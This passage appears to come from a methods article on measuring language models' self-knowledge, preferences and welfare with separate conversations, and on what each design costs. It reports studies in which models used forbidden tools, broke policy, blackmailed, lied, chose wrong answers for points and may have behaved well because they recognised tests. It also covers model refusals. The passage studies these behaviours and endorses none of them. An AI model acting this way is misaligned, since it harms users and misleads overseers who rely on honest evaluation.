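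If the researcher asks for a prediction and then runs the test in the same conversation, the model might predict that it will never give in, then stand firm when the user objects because its prediction is already in the conversation. It might now give in only 5 times in 100, and the prediction would look nearly perfect only because making it changed the behaviour. If the researcher runs the test first and then asks what the model does when users push back, the model can be right every time by describing what it has just done. Any other model could give the same answer from the transcript.

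With the prediction in one conversation and the test in others, the model still predicts that it would never give in, and it still gives in 30 times in 100, so its prediction is 30 percentage points too low. An accurate prediction of 30% wouldn't have been enough to show self-knowledge, since a model could also get that figure from training text about how AI assistants usually behave.

### Predicting a reply to a hypothetical prompt

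Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, used an early version of the separated design. They asked a model to predict a property of its reply to a hypothetical prompt, and compared the prediction with the model's actual reply to that prompt.

Binder and colleagues also needed to rule out that the model was relying on information available to everyone, so they trained a second model on examples of the first model's behaviour and had it make the same predictions. If the first model still predicts itself better, it may have information about itself that its past outputs don't contain. They also changed a model's behaviour and found that its predictions changed accordingly. They concluded that models can introspect on simple tasks, but the researchers did not succeed on more complex tasks or ones that required generalising beyond the training distribution.

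The comparison with a second model is hard to interpret. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that two models may differ in their training data or in what they learn easily, so the second model might simply be worse at picking up the first one's habits. The paper also notes that the models in *Looking Inward* needed fine-tuning (further training) before they showed strong signs of introspection.

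Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, repeated this kind of training on four newer models, with 30,000 examples of properties such as the second word of a reply. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on new prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6%. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 43.2%. The other three models improved by between 9 and 36 points.

However, the training hardly helped the models predict how often they would do something across many situations. For Llama, the correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.18 before training and 0.19 after. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that a model asked about its next reply can start to compute that reply and report on it. A rate across hundreds of situations isn't present in any single computation, so the model would need another way to predict it.

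Researchers also trained models on records of the models' own measured rates of behaviour, which improved some predictions but changed the behaviour too. A model could then accurately describe how it behaved before the training but not how it behaved afterwards. Using separate conversations can't prevent this, because the training alters the weights that produce both the prediction and the behaviour.

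### Nine behaviours and a question about AI in general

The main experiment in *Strangers to Themselves* tested nine models from six companies. It tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both with and without reasoning, which makes 12 entries in total. The other six models were smaller, such as GPT-5.4 Nano and Llama-3.3-70B.

Blandfort and Pawar measured nine behaviours. Four came from tests in which the model acts over several steps:

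- using a forbidden tool under pressure
- breaking an airline's policy when a customer demands it
- handing such a customer over to a human
- blackmail and similar harmful acts in a fictional company

The other five were demographic bias, accuracy on exam questions, giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer, picking a wrong answer because it earns more points, and lying under pressure.

Each test had several conditions. For giving in, the conditions were 57 exam subjects, and the final analysis used 23 of them. A typical question described the situation and asked the model in how many out of 100 such cases it would change its answer. The score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions, so a model scored well if it predicted higher rates for the subjects in which it gave in more often.

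Measured rates are noisy, so even a model with perfect self-knowledge could not predict them exactly. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated the reliability of each set of rates, which is the correlation they would expect between two independent measurements. The highest correlation that such a model's predictions could reach with the measured rates is the square root of the reliability. They dropped a set if its reliability was below 0.5 (a maximum correlation of 0.71) or if the rates didn't vary at all. This left 93 of the 108 combinations of model and test.

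The table shows the average correlations with the model's measured behaviour.

| Information in the question | The model's answers about itself | Its answers about capable AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The last two columns show that a model predicted its own behaviour no better when the question was about itself than when it was about AI agents in general (the difference was −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.03). This is a reason not to read the 0.24 as modest self-knowledge.

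The comparison unfairly favours the last column because averaging several models' answers cancels some of their individual errors. Blandfort and Pawar also compared single models, which avoids this problem. When models saw the exact questions, their answers correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

The 0.04 in the first row also needs some caution, because models often gave the same answer for every condition, usually zero, and Blandfort and Pawar scored this as a correlation of zero. The low correlation shows that the answers were useless for telling the conditions apart, but a model that denies all bad behaviour might still have information about its behaviour that it doesn't report. Methods that let models answer deniably did not generally recover any such information.

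A failure to predict is only informative if there is something specific to the model to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated this as

1 − (r / c)²,

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of other models, and c is the highest correlation that the noise allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, about 56% of the reliable variation is specific to the model. For exam accuracy the figure was only about 4%, because the models found the same subjects hard. It was about 97% for breaking airline policy, but that test had only seven conditions, and the models saw just the start of each interaction even in the version with the exact questions.

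After Blandfort and Pawar controlled for other models' behaviour, predictions based on the exact questions still correlated with a model's own behaviour at 0.12 (interval 0.05 to 0.20). This small correlation could reflect a little self-knowledge, or a general skill at reading the questions that the other models' behaviour didn't capture.

When harmful behaviours were described in general terms, models' estimates of their own rates were 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general. This resembles the flattering answers models give to personality questionnaires, although here each question was asked in a separate conversation.

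The larger models were no better at describing themselves, but the estimated difference of 0.02 has an interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so they may be somewhat better. Some of them never misbehaved in certain tests, so they had no misbehaviour to predict there. They may have behaved well because they recognised the tests.

### Repeatable answers from a shared source

These self-descriptions were highly repeatable. When Blandfort and Pawar split repeated predictions into two halves, the halves correlated at 0.8 to 0.95. The models answered at a temperature of zero, which probably accounts for some of this consistency. Still, random variation in the self-descriptions can't explain why they predicted behaviour so poorly.

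Getting the same prediction in every fresh conversation isn't evidence of self-knowledge, because every conversation starts from the same weights. If a model has learned from its training text that AI assistants stand by correct answers, it can predict in all of 50 new conversations that it will do so, and still give in 30% of the time when a user disagrees.

Different models can also give the same generic description of themselves. Among the smaller models, self-reports about demographic bias correlated at 0.74 with one another but at only 0.35 with the reporting model's own behaviour. For exam accuracy, the figures were 0.38 and 0.12. When asked about forbidden tools, every model denied that it would use them in any condition. Blandfort and Pawar think the models share a picture of AI assistants from their training text. That would fit these results, but they did not test where the picture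 comes from.

Generic self-description is therefore a form of residual leakage, which separate conversations don't remove.

Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, provide more direct evidence that training can install such a description. They compared 67 base models with post-trained versions of the same models. Post-training is the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. One scale measures how far a model describes itself as warm, absorbed and finding meaning in things. Post-training raised this score in 62 of the 67 pairs, and the average score rose for each of the 11 organisations' models. In an earlier test of 41 models, scores on the researchers' scales correlated at 0.93 with those from eight months before, even though each item was presented in a separate context window. A self-description can therefore be very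 stable because post-training installed it, regardless of how the model actually behaves.

### Comparing self-reports between models

A generic answer can predict the situations in which a model will misbehave, because many models misbehave in the same ones, but it can't predict which of two models is more cautious. If every model describes itself as equally cautious, the descriptions can't correlate with differences in behaviour. Contreras (2026) made this comparison between models in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*.

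Earlier failures might have been due to questionnaires designed for people, so Contreras wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. Contreras then used factor analysis, which groups items whose answers vary together, to build five scales from 100 items.

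Contreras observed the models' behaviour in separate conversations, giving every model 20 ordinary user requests five times each and collecting 2,500 replies in total. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these replies on the same five traits, and three language models rated all 2,500.

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Judge and human ratings | Reliability of human ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
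| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 | |

The first two columns are correlations across the 25 models. The average of 0.09 has a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18, so self-reports predicted little of how the models differed in behaviour. The questionnaire was very repeatable, with correlations of at least 0.965 between runs at a temperature of 1.

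The result for guardedness is the most informative because people rated that trait more reliably than any other. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

Verbosity may be an exception. A reliability of 0.31 limits the possible correlation to about 0.56, and the observed correlation of 0.40 is 71% of that. However, the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and the self-reports hardly predicted how many words the models wrote (0.12). With only 25 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to differ significantly from zero, so Contreras's results can't rule out weak self-knowledge on any one trait.

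Separate measurements can also agree misleadingly, as they did for responsiveness. Self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the language-model judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with the human ratings, a difference that is only just significant (p = 0.042, without correction for multiple tests). A researcher who used only language models as judges would have concluded that the self-reports were fairly accurate. Perhaps the judges and the models describing themselves have learned a similar idea of a good assistant.

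### Agreeing with a statement and its opposite

Differences between models' self-reports may not even reflect differences in how they describe themselves. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff gave 56 models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, asking each item in a new chat. They compared each model's ratings of ordinary items, such as "I worry about things", with its ratings of reversed items, such as "I keep my cool".

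Let m be the middle of the scale, θ the respondent's trait and b a general tendency to give high or low ratings. Apart from noise, the average ratings are

- ordinary items: θ + b
- reversed items: 2m − θ + b

On a scale from 1 to 5, an anxious person with θ = 4 and b = 0 scores 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones. A model with θ = 3 and b = 1 scores 4 on both kinds of item. The two averages should be negatively correlated if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positively correlated if they differ mainly in b.

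For neuroticism, the correlation ρ was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the models. The term b accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the differences between respondents, which is 9% for people and 84% for models. Across all five traits, the share was 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models.

Five of the models gave every item the same rating. Without them, the formula gives 78–87%, so they aren't the main reason for the result. Most of the models were open, with at most 70 billion parameters. Meyer and colleagues found less bias in the ten proprietary models, though still more than in the average person.

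Bias explains 81–90% of the variation between models, not 81–90% of any one answer. If training makes models alike in a trait, even a modest difference in b can account for most of the remaining variation. A ranking based on an unbalanced questionnaire could therefore mostly reflect how readily models choose high numbers.

This tendency can also make a questionnaire look reliable. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 scales and tasks, and the models answered most consistently on scales with few or no reversed items, where Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. When about half the items were reversed, consistency fell to around zero. The pattern was the same whether or not the open models could see earlier items. An inflated alpha can therefore come from carry-over, as in the earlier example of a model without any trait, or from a bias that persists in a fresh conversation. Reversed items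 can reveal this bias without changing the conversation.

### Different wordings of the same question

Using separate conversations lets researchers fairly compare a model's prediction with its behaviour, and its predictions with those of another model that has the same information. They can check whether a prediction is specific to the model by comparing it with other models' behaviour, and use reliability estimates to check whether noise could explain a poor prediction. They still need to ask the question in several ways, because the result may depend on the wording.

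Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, tested 13 small open models on personality questionnaires. They gave the models five very different personas, and wrote five equivalent versions each of the persona description, the instruction, the item and the symbols for the answer options. For a substantial share of the items, differences between equivalent versions explained more of the variation in answers than the personas did. In most models, the instruction and the option symbols mattered more than the wording of the persona or the item, so paraphrasing only the items would miss much of this effect.

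Some results stay similar when the questions are reworded. Plisiecki and colleagues wrote three versions of their questionnaire that had no text in common, and scores on the same scale correlated at 0.84 between versions, compared with 0.27 for scores on different scales. But a statistic they had calculated for individual items was much less stable. It correlated with its original values at 0.54 when they repeated the same items, 0.39 when they paraphrased them, and 0.11 when they wrote new items for the same traits. They therefore interpret only the scale scores.

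Blandfort and Pawar checked whether wording affected their comparison on the six smaller models. When a situation was described as happening to "you", the models' predictions correlated with their behaviour at 0.11 when the question was about the model and at 0.19 when it was about AI agents in general. When the same situation was described in the third person, the correlations were 0.07 and 0.06 respectively. The advantage of asking about AI agents in general therefore appeared only with the first wording.

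The difference in the level of the answers was more robust. In the third-person version, 75% of the answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 54% of those about AI agents in general. When models explained their answers to "would you" questions, they tended to state a policy, such as that they would not do it, whereas they estimated a frequency when asked about a typical assistant. An answer of 0% may therefore describe what the model should do rather than estimate how often it does it.

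## Ratings and choices as separate evidence about preferences and welfare

Researchers can check a model's prediction about its own behavior by observing what it does, but they have no such check for a preference. If a model rates debugging 8 out of 10, they have no record of how much it really likes debugging to compare with the rating. The best they can do is measure the preference another way and see whether the results match. The same is true of welfare, meaning how well or badly things are going for a model, if they can go well or badly for it at all.

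Economists have the same problem when they try to value things that nobody sells, such as clean rivers. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, apply the economists' methods to language models. One concept they borrow is convergent validity, the extent to which different measures of the same thing agree. They had models vote on water-quality policies as advisers to a household, then used two formulas to calculate from the votes how much each policy was worth to the household. The formulas mostly supported the same conclusions. Such agreement is evidence only if the measures could have disagreed, and Alexander and Kling call this a weak test because both formulas used the same votes.

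### How much a match is worth

Suppose a model with a real preference chooses the task it rated higher 90% of the time. A model whose ratings are arbitrary does so 50% of the time when the ratings and choices come from separate conversations. The evidence from one match is the ratio

P(match | real preference) / P(match | arbitrary ratings) = 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8.

If the pairs of tasks are independent, ten matches out of ten favour a real preference by 1.8^10, or about 357 to 1. In a shared conversation, the model with arbitrary ratings may also match 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and we can't distinguish the two models by counting matches, however many there are.

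Asking for a rating and a choice in the same conversation can also make them disagree. A model that has just rated debugging at 8 might pick the other task for variety, and in Armstrong's experiment an earlier Yes often made the next Yes less likely.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found something similar with values. They gave 24 models pairs drawn from 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, and asked which value in each pair mattered more. They then gave the models 3,000 moral dilemmas and worked out which values the models' choices favoured. In one experiment, they put a model's own stated ranking in the system prompt before the dilemmas. The choices of a few models, such as Gemma-3-4B, moved modestly towards their ranking. The choices of many others moved further from it, consistently so for the Claude models.

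The number of values may affect how well this technique works. Mahajan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which it improved agreement by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six. A ranking of 16 values may be hard to apply to a complicated dilemma. The ranking also appeared in a system prompt rather than as the models' own earlier answer, so keeping the conversation history could have a different effect.

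### Rating a conversation and choosing between two

Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, describes a large welfare study in which Ren and colleagues compared models' ratings of whole conversations with their choices between them. They showed a model two transcripts, formatted as if it had taken part in both, and asked which experience had made it "more happy / less sad". Separately, they showed a model one transcript and asked how happy it had made the model feel, from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, the two measures correlated at 0.47 on average.

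The choice prompt contains no ratings, so the models can't have matched their choices to their ratings by reading them. But both prompts contain the transcripts, and a model could answer both questions by judging how pleasant a conversation would seem to most people. Williams argues that experiments like this don't adequately distinguish pleasure and displeasure from preferences, value judgments or role-play.

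A much smaller experiment in 2026 compared ratings and choices in Llama-3.1-70B. In each conversation, the user asked for a summary of meeting notes and then scolded the model for eight turns. The experimenter wrote three versions of the scolding and gave each one six four-turn endings, ranging from an apology with praise to further scolding. After every turn, the model rated how it was doing from 1 to 7. It later read pairs of complete transcripts, labelled A and B, and chose the one that had been better to go through.

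The experimenter made 84 comparisons and presented each one twice, with the labels swapped. In 55 of them, the model chose the same transcript both times, and the experimenter dropped the other 29. A model that chose at random would pass this check about half the time, so passing it is not strong evidence of a preference. However, the model chose the ending with an apology and praise in every comparison that included it and passed the check.

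The ratings did not reliably predict these choices. In one comparison, both transcripts contained the same 13 turns, but one ended with the apology and praise while the other ended with scolding. The ratings totaled 48.4 for the first and 52.8 for the second, yet the model chose the first with a probability of about 1. The final rating didn't reliably predict the choices either. In another comparison, the model chose the transcript with the lower final rating (1.29 against 1.85) with a probability of 0.82.

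The published description does not specify whether the ratings stayed in the conversation. They probably did not, because the experimenter calculated them from the probabilities of the seven digits, which doesn't require adding an answer to the transcript. If the ratings did stay, each one could have influenced the next, and the model could also have read them when making its choices.

Both answers could be true despite the mismatch. People looking back on an experience often give extra weight to how it ended, so someone can report feeling better on average during one experience and still prefer another in hindsight. A model might do the same, or it might have learned from human writing that an apology makes a better ending.

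Some evidence supports the second explanation. Other models judging the same transcripts made the same choice as Llama-3.1-70B in 122 of the 131 comparisons where both gave a stable answer. The other models had not taken part in these conversations, so the choices probably reflect a widely shared judgment about the text. This was a small study of one task, and most of its results come from one model.

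### Topics a model names and rooms it visits

Tagliabue and Dung (*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, 2025) compared what three Claude models said they liked with how the models behaved. They first asked each model what it would most like to talk about, using three wordings and 100 separate requests for each. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often named consciousness, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 more often named AI and creativity.

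The researchers then placed the model in a virtual environment with four rooms of 20 letters each. One room contained letters about the model's stated interests, and the others contained coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. In some sessions the model could explore freely. In others, after it had read four letters, entering a room either cost the model coins or earned it coins. The room with its favourite topics then cost ten times as much to enter as the room with criticism, or earned it a tenth as much.

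The table shows the average share of letters that the model read in the room with its stated interests. Reading equally in all four rooms would give 25%.

| Model | Free exploration | Favourite room costs most | Favourite room pays least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

Tagliabue and Dung describe these results as reliable correlations between stated preferences and behaviour, but they report shares like these and not correlation coefficients.

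The model stated its interests in separate conversations from the room visits, so it couldn't look up what it had said. Within a session, however, it could see up to 100 of its recent actions, its descriptions of the rooms and the beginnings of its replies to letters. Reading three letters about consciousness could influence which letter it read next, so the independent observations are the ten sessions in each condition, not the 100 or more letters. The standard errors for free exploration, calculated from the sessions, are about 3 points for Opus 4 and 5 points for Sonnet 4, so both models clearly favoured the room with their stated interests.

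This agreement is informative because the two measures could have disagreed, as they did for Sonnet 3.7. But it doesn't show that the models have individual tastes, since many models might prefer a discussion of consciousness to repetitive tasks or insults. A stricter test would give each model a choice between letters about its own stated interests and letters about another model's.

The sessions with coins are harder to interpret. Tagliabue and Dung think the favourite room's share of about 25% still suggests a strong preference, because such a price difference should have brought it close to zero. However, the models paid to enter a room, not for each letter, and nobody had told them what the coins were for. Opus 4 finished its paid sessions with at least 128 of its 200 coins, so it could easily afford the expensive room. In the sessions with rewards, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had also read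 more than a third of their letters before the rewards began.

### A welfare scale that moves with the prompt

Tagliabue and Dung also gave the three Claude models and Hermes 3.1, an open model based on Llama, a 42-item questionnaire about well-being. It covers areas such as autonomy, personal growth and purpose in life, and total scores run from 42 to 294. Every item went to a fresh instance of the model. The researchers then made changes to the prompt that shouldn't affect a model's well-being. These are the average totals, with about 20 runs in each condition:

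| Change to the prompt | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 3.7 | Hermes 3.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 178 | 170 | 210 | 161 |
| Answer in a code block | 204 | 191 | 213 | 165 |
| End each sentence with a maths symbol | 194 | 172 | 194 | 173 |
| Add a flower emoji after every word | 199 | 175 | refused | 183 |
| First rate an unrelated dialogue | 199 | 202 | 253 | 167 |
| Pretend to dislike cats | 195 | 198 | 236 | 155 |

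Repeating the questionnaire would not have revealed this problem. With an unchanged prompt, the standard deviation between runs was only 4 to 9 points, while the dialogue raised Sonnet 3.7's total by 43, or about one point per item on a seven-point scale. (The dialogue was about two people who feel insecure, and the model had to rate whether it was suitable for a newspaper. That makes it more than a change of wording, and it also put another judgment before the self-rating.)

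Within each condition, the answers to different items were mostly consistent with each other. Tagliabue and Dung suggest that a model with no memory of its other answers may need a stable internal reference point to achieve this. A shared prompt could also produce this consistency, which would be another form of residual leakage. All 42 items came with the same dialogue or the same dislike of cats, which could push every answer in the same direction.

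The consistency check requires that answers within most of the six areas don't vary too much, so even a model that always chose "neither agree nor disagree" would pass it perfectly, with a total of 168. With no change to the prompt, three of the four models scored between 161 and 178. Many neutral answers could produce these totals, but so could a mixture of positive and negative ones.

### Disagreement that comes from the format

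A model's ratings and choices can disagree even when they are collected in separate conversations and its preference is stable. Suppose a model's liking for debugging is 7.2 on a ten-point scale and its liking for writing product descriptions is 6.9. It will rate both at 7 if it has to answer in whole numbers, but it may pick debugging every time if it has to choose between them. The ratings suggest indifference and the choices suggest a firm preference, though neither is false.

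Alexander and Kling found a much larger discrepancy in their water-quality study. They collected ten independent votes on each policy at each tax level. In the first round, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted in favour every time, even at $3,000 a year for a household earning $75,000. But when they asked for the highest tax that a richer household, earning $100,000, should accept, its median answers were between $575 and $1,650, depending on the policy. Asking the model to reason before naming an amount multiplied its answers by 2.8.

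These questions were about advice to a household, not the model's own preferences, but they show how much answers in two formats can differ when earlier answers cannot affect later ones. A tendency to say yes could explain the votes, and Alexander and Kling have not yet tested whether swapping the two options changes the votes.

Mahajan and colleagues changed only the answer options. When Llama-3.1-405B had to pick one of two values and one of two actions, its stated ranking of values correlated at about 0.2 with the ranking implied by its choices of action. When the question about values also allowed "equal preference" or "depends", the correlation rose to about 0.7. The researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings, so adding these options probably removed many comparisons in which the model had no clear preference.

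When models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Some models gave a neutral answer to nearly every dilemma, leaving too few choices to rank the values reliably. A low correlation in this case doesn't mean the models act against their stated values.

In the format that allowed neutral answers only for the values, more capable models showed better agreement between statements and choices (a rank correlation of 0.58 across 16 models). There was no significant relationship between capability and agreement in the other two formats.

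Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, tried to measure how much the format matters for questions about welfare. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, losing memory between conversations and being able to leave a distressing one. There were five formats:

- choosing between two outcomes
- giving up points to avoid a cost described in numbers
- giving up points to avoid a cost described in words
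- stating how much of one outcome is worth how much of another
- predicting one's own next choice

Hung then split the differences between models' patterns of preferences into a part that stays the same across formats and a part that changes with the format. The part that changes made up 87.6% of the total. In simulated data with no format effect, it made up less than 36.5% in 95% of cases.

Averaging a model's profile over more formats makes it more reliable, but the improvement is slow. Averaged over the five formats, the profile had a reliability of 0.348 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hung reports that a reliability of 0.80 would require about 38 formats. If g is the reliability with n formats, g / (1 − g) grows in proportion to n, and it would have to rise from 0.53 with five formats to 4 for a reliability of 0.80. The same formula gives a reliability of only about 0.10 for a single format.

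These figures concern differences between models, so if every model preferred interesting work to repetitive work in all five formats, that agreement would not count towards either part. The formats also don't measure exactly the same thing, since a model may dislike an outcome without being willing to give up points to avoid it. The main analysis covers only five models, because the other three gave too few usable answers.

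Claude Opus 4.8 was one of those three. Tagliabue and Dung had a similar problem with their questionnaire, because most of the commercial models they tried refused to answer 80–100% of the time. Studies of this kind therefore mainly describe models whose training lets them answer.

### Welfare interviews by developers

Developers have started to act on evidence about what models prefer. According to Hung, Anthropic committed in November 2025 to interview every model before retiring it and to publish the answers. The interview is supposed to cover the model's retirement and its successors. Anthropic has also let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end abusive conversations, and Tagliabue and Dung note that the company presented this as part of its welfare research.

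In a conventional interview, all the questions are asked in one conversation, so earlier answers can affect later ones. If a model says that it accepts being withdrawn and then speaks warmly of its successor, the second answer adds little support for the first. A rating from a fresh conversation would be better evidence, but readers need to know the system prompt and any earlier text in each conversation to judge whether the two are separate.

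Hung included an open-ended retirement interview modelled on Anthropic's commitment, but it produced transcripts rather than scores, so it was not part of the comparison of formats. It is still unknown whether such interviews agree with ratings or choices better than the five formats agree with one another.

Agreement between separate measures can also come from training. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to choose between pairs of tasks, the model's strongest preference was against harmful ones, such as engineering a deadly virus. A model trained to refuse such tasks would probably reject them in interviews, ratings and choices, whether or not doing them would be bad for it.

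Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, therefore ask for more than agreement between measures. They use "functional welfare" for states that resemble welfare and influence a model's behaviour, whatever the model's moral status. They propose that such a state should also predict behaviour outside the setting that produced it. A model trained to have higher or lower functional welfare should still differ from the original model when both get the same conversation history. Without this last test, researchers couldn't rule out that a model trained to sound unhappy gives low ratings because it has read its own gloomy replies. When the history is the same, any remaining difference has to come from the weights.

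## Planning a study with separate conversations, and what it costs

Suppose a researcher has prepared 100 questions to find out what kinds of work a model prefers. Forty ask for ratings, and forty ask about choices between tasks. The other twenty are behaviour tests, in which the model has two jobs waiting and time for only one, and the researcher records which one it starts.

| Questions | Number | Design | Reason |
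| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate how much you like a task, from 0 to 10 | 30 | Fresh conversation | An earlier rating would give the model a number to compare with |
| Rate a task at the end of a long debugging session | 10 | Forked question | The session should affect the answer, but the other ratings should not |
| Choose between two tasks | 30 | Fresh conversation | The model must not see its ratings |
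| Explain a choice you have just made | 10 | Retained history | The question makes no sense without the choice |
| Start one of two waiting jobs | 20 | Fresh conversation for each test, retained history within it | The model works over several steps and has to see what it has done so far |

A question can go in a fresh conversation if it makes sense on its own. A request to explain a choice depends on the earlier answer, so the researcher makes it right after the choice and then ends that conversation. The explanation shows how the model accounts for its choice, but it isn't separate evidence of a preference.

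The ten forked ratings all start from the same session, so they will tend to be high or low together. A researcher who wants to draw conclusions about debugging sessions in general needs several sessions, not more forks of one.

Separate conversations can't show how often a high rating and a matching choice would occur together, but this study doesn't need to know that.

### Checking an answer without showing it

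The researcher may also want to check some answers by asking the same question in other words. The rephrased question doesn't depend on the first answer, and the check is more informative if the model can't see that answer.

Work on factual errors provides a precedent. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had Llama 65B draft an answer, write questions to check its facts, answer those questions and then revise the draft. For example, if the draft listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, the model could write the question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"

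The study compared three ways of answering the checking questions. In the joint version, the model wrote and answered them in one prompt that also contained the draft. In the two-step version, it answered them all in a new prompt without the draft. In the factored version, it answered each question in a separate prompt.

| | People born in a city (precision) | Wikipedia categories (precision) | Short factual questions (F1) | Biographies (FactScore) |
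| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No checking | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 55.9 |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.21 | not tested | not tested |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 63.7 |

Precision is the share of listed items that are correct. F1 also accounts for missing items. FactScore is the percentage of statements that an automatic fact-checker marks as supported.

Hiding the draft helped on all four tasks, though on all but the Wikipedia categories it helped less than adding the checking step did. Separating the checking questions from each other made little further difference. On the city lists, the factored version did slightly worse than the two-step version, with about 44 wrong names instead of 38 over 56 test questions and the same number of correct ones.

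The best result for biographies, 71.4, came when the model answered the checking questions without the draft in its context, then compared each answer with the draft in an additional prompt. In a study of self-reports, the researcher can make this comparison instead of the model.

The wording of the checking question also mattered. With separate prompts, open questions gave a precision of 0.22 on the Wikipedia categories, and yes/no questions that contained the claim gave 0.19. In examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim whether or not it was true. Asking "You rated debugging 8, is that right?" would therefore bring the earlier answer into a fresh conversation, while asking for a new rating would not.

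Later papers have adapted the method. *Agent-based Learning of Materials Datasets from Scientific Literature* (2023) has an agent answer its checking questions independently but lets users write the questions. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) trains models to verify facts as part of their own reasoning, without an outside check. The main evidence for hiding the draft comes from a 2023 model, so we don't know how much this would help a current model. No one can look up the right answer to a self-report, so two matching ratings show only that the answer is repeatable.

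### What each design costs

Suppose a study asks 100 short questions, with 200 tokens of fixed instructions and 50 tokens for each question and answer combined. Asking all the questions in a single call takes 200 + 100 × 50 = 5,200 tokens, while asking each one in a fresh conversation takes 100 × (200 + 50) = 25,000.

With retained history, the model processes 250 tokens at the first turn, 300 at the second and 5,200 at the last. The total is

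100 × 200 + 50 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 20,000 + 252,500 = 272,500.

The total for retained history grows roughly with the square of the number of questions. Doubling the questionnaire to 200 items would double the tokens used in fresh conversations but raise the total for retained history to 1,045,000 tokens.

Forking all 100 questions from a 20,000-token conversation takes 100 × 20,050 tokens, or about 2 million. The planned study forks only ten questions from the long session, but those ten still take 13 times as many tokens as the 60 short questions in fresh conversations.

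Prices put these numbers in perspective. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. If 40 of the 50 tokens are the question and 10 are the answer, 100 questions cost:

| Design | Tokens | Without caching | With caching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-call questionnaire | 5,200 | $0.04 | $0.04 |
| Fresh conversations | 25,000 | $0.12 | $0.12 |
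| Retained history | 272,500 | $1.11 | $0.11 |
| Forked questions | 2,005,000 | $8.04 | $0.53 |

Fresh conversations are cheap because the questions are short. If the model writes 500 tokens of reasoning before each answer, every design that gives each question its own reply costs $1.00 more. Without the reasoning, the difference in cost between fresh conversations and a single call is far less than that.

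### Why caching doesn't mix the branches

As a model processes a prompt, it computes internal states for each token and uses them to process later tokens. With prompt caching, the provider saves these states for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when another request starts with exactly the same text. All 100 forks start with the same 20,000 tokens, so the model only has to process those tokens in full once.

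The states of a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The shared conversation comes before the forked question, so its saved states contain nothing about the question or its answer. A fork that asks about debugging and one that asks about product descriptions both reuse the states up to the point where their texts diverge. Anthropic says the response is identical to the one the model would give without caching. OpenAI also says caching does not change how the model generates its output, but adds that identical requests may still produce different answers.

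Saving the states costs 1.25 times the normal input price. Reusing them costs a tenth of the normal input price or less, depending on the model, and a twentieth for Claude Opus 5.5. The researcher has to mark the end of the shared conversation so that the provider saves up to that point. If the marker comes after the question, each fork saves a slightly different text that no other fork can use, and the bill rises from about $8 to $10. The researcher should also send one fork and wait for its response to start before sending the others, because the saved states aren't available until then.

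To get the discount, a prompt must have at least 512 tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, 1,024 for OpenAI's models since GPT-5.6, and 4,096 for the Gemini 3 models that Google lists. A new conversation of 250 tokens therefore gets no discount. OpenAI suggests that developers consider lengthening short instructions to reach the minimum. By its formula, this would save money on 100 requests with 200 tokens of instructions. But a researcher would save only a few cents, and the 824 tokens added to every context window could shift all the answers.

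### How separate conversations can still share information

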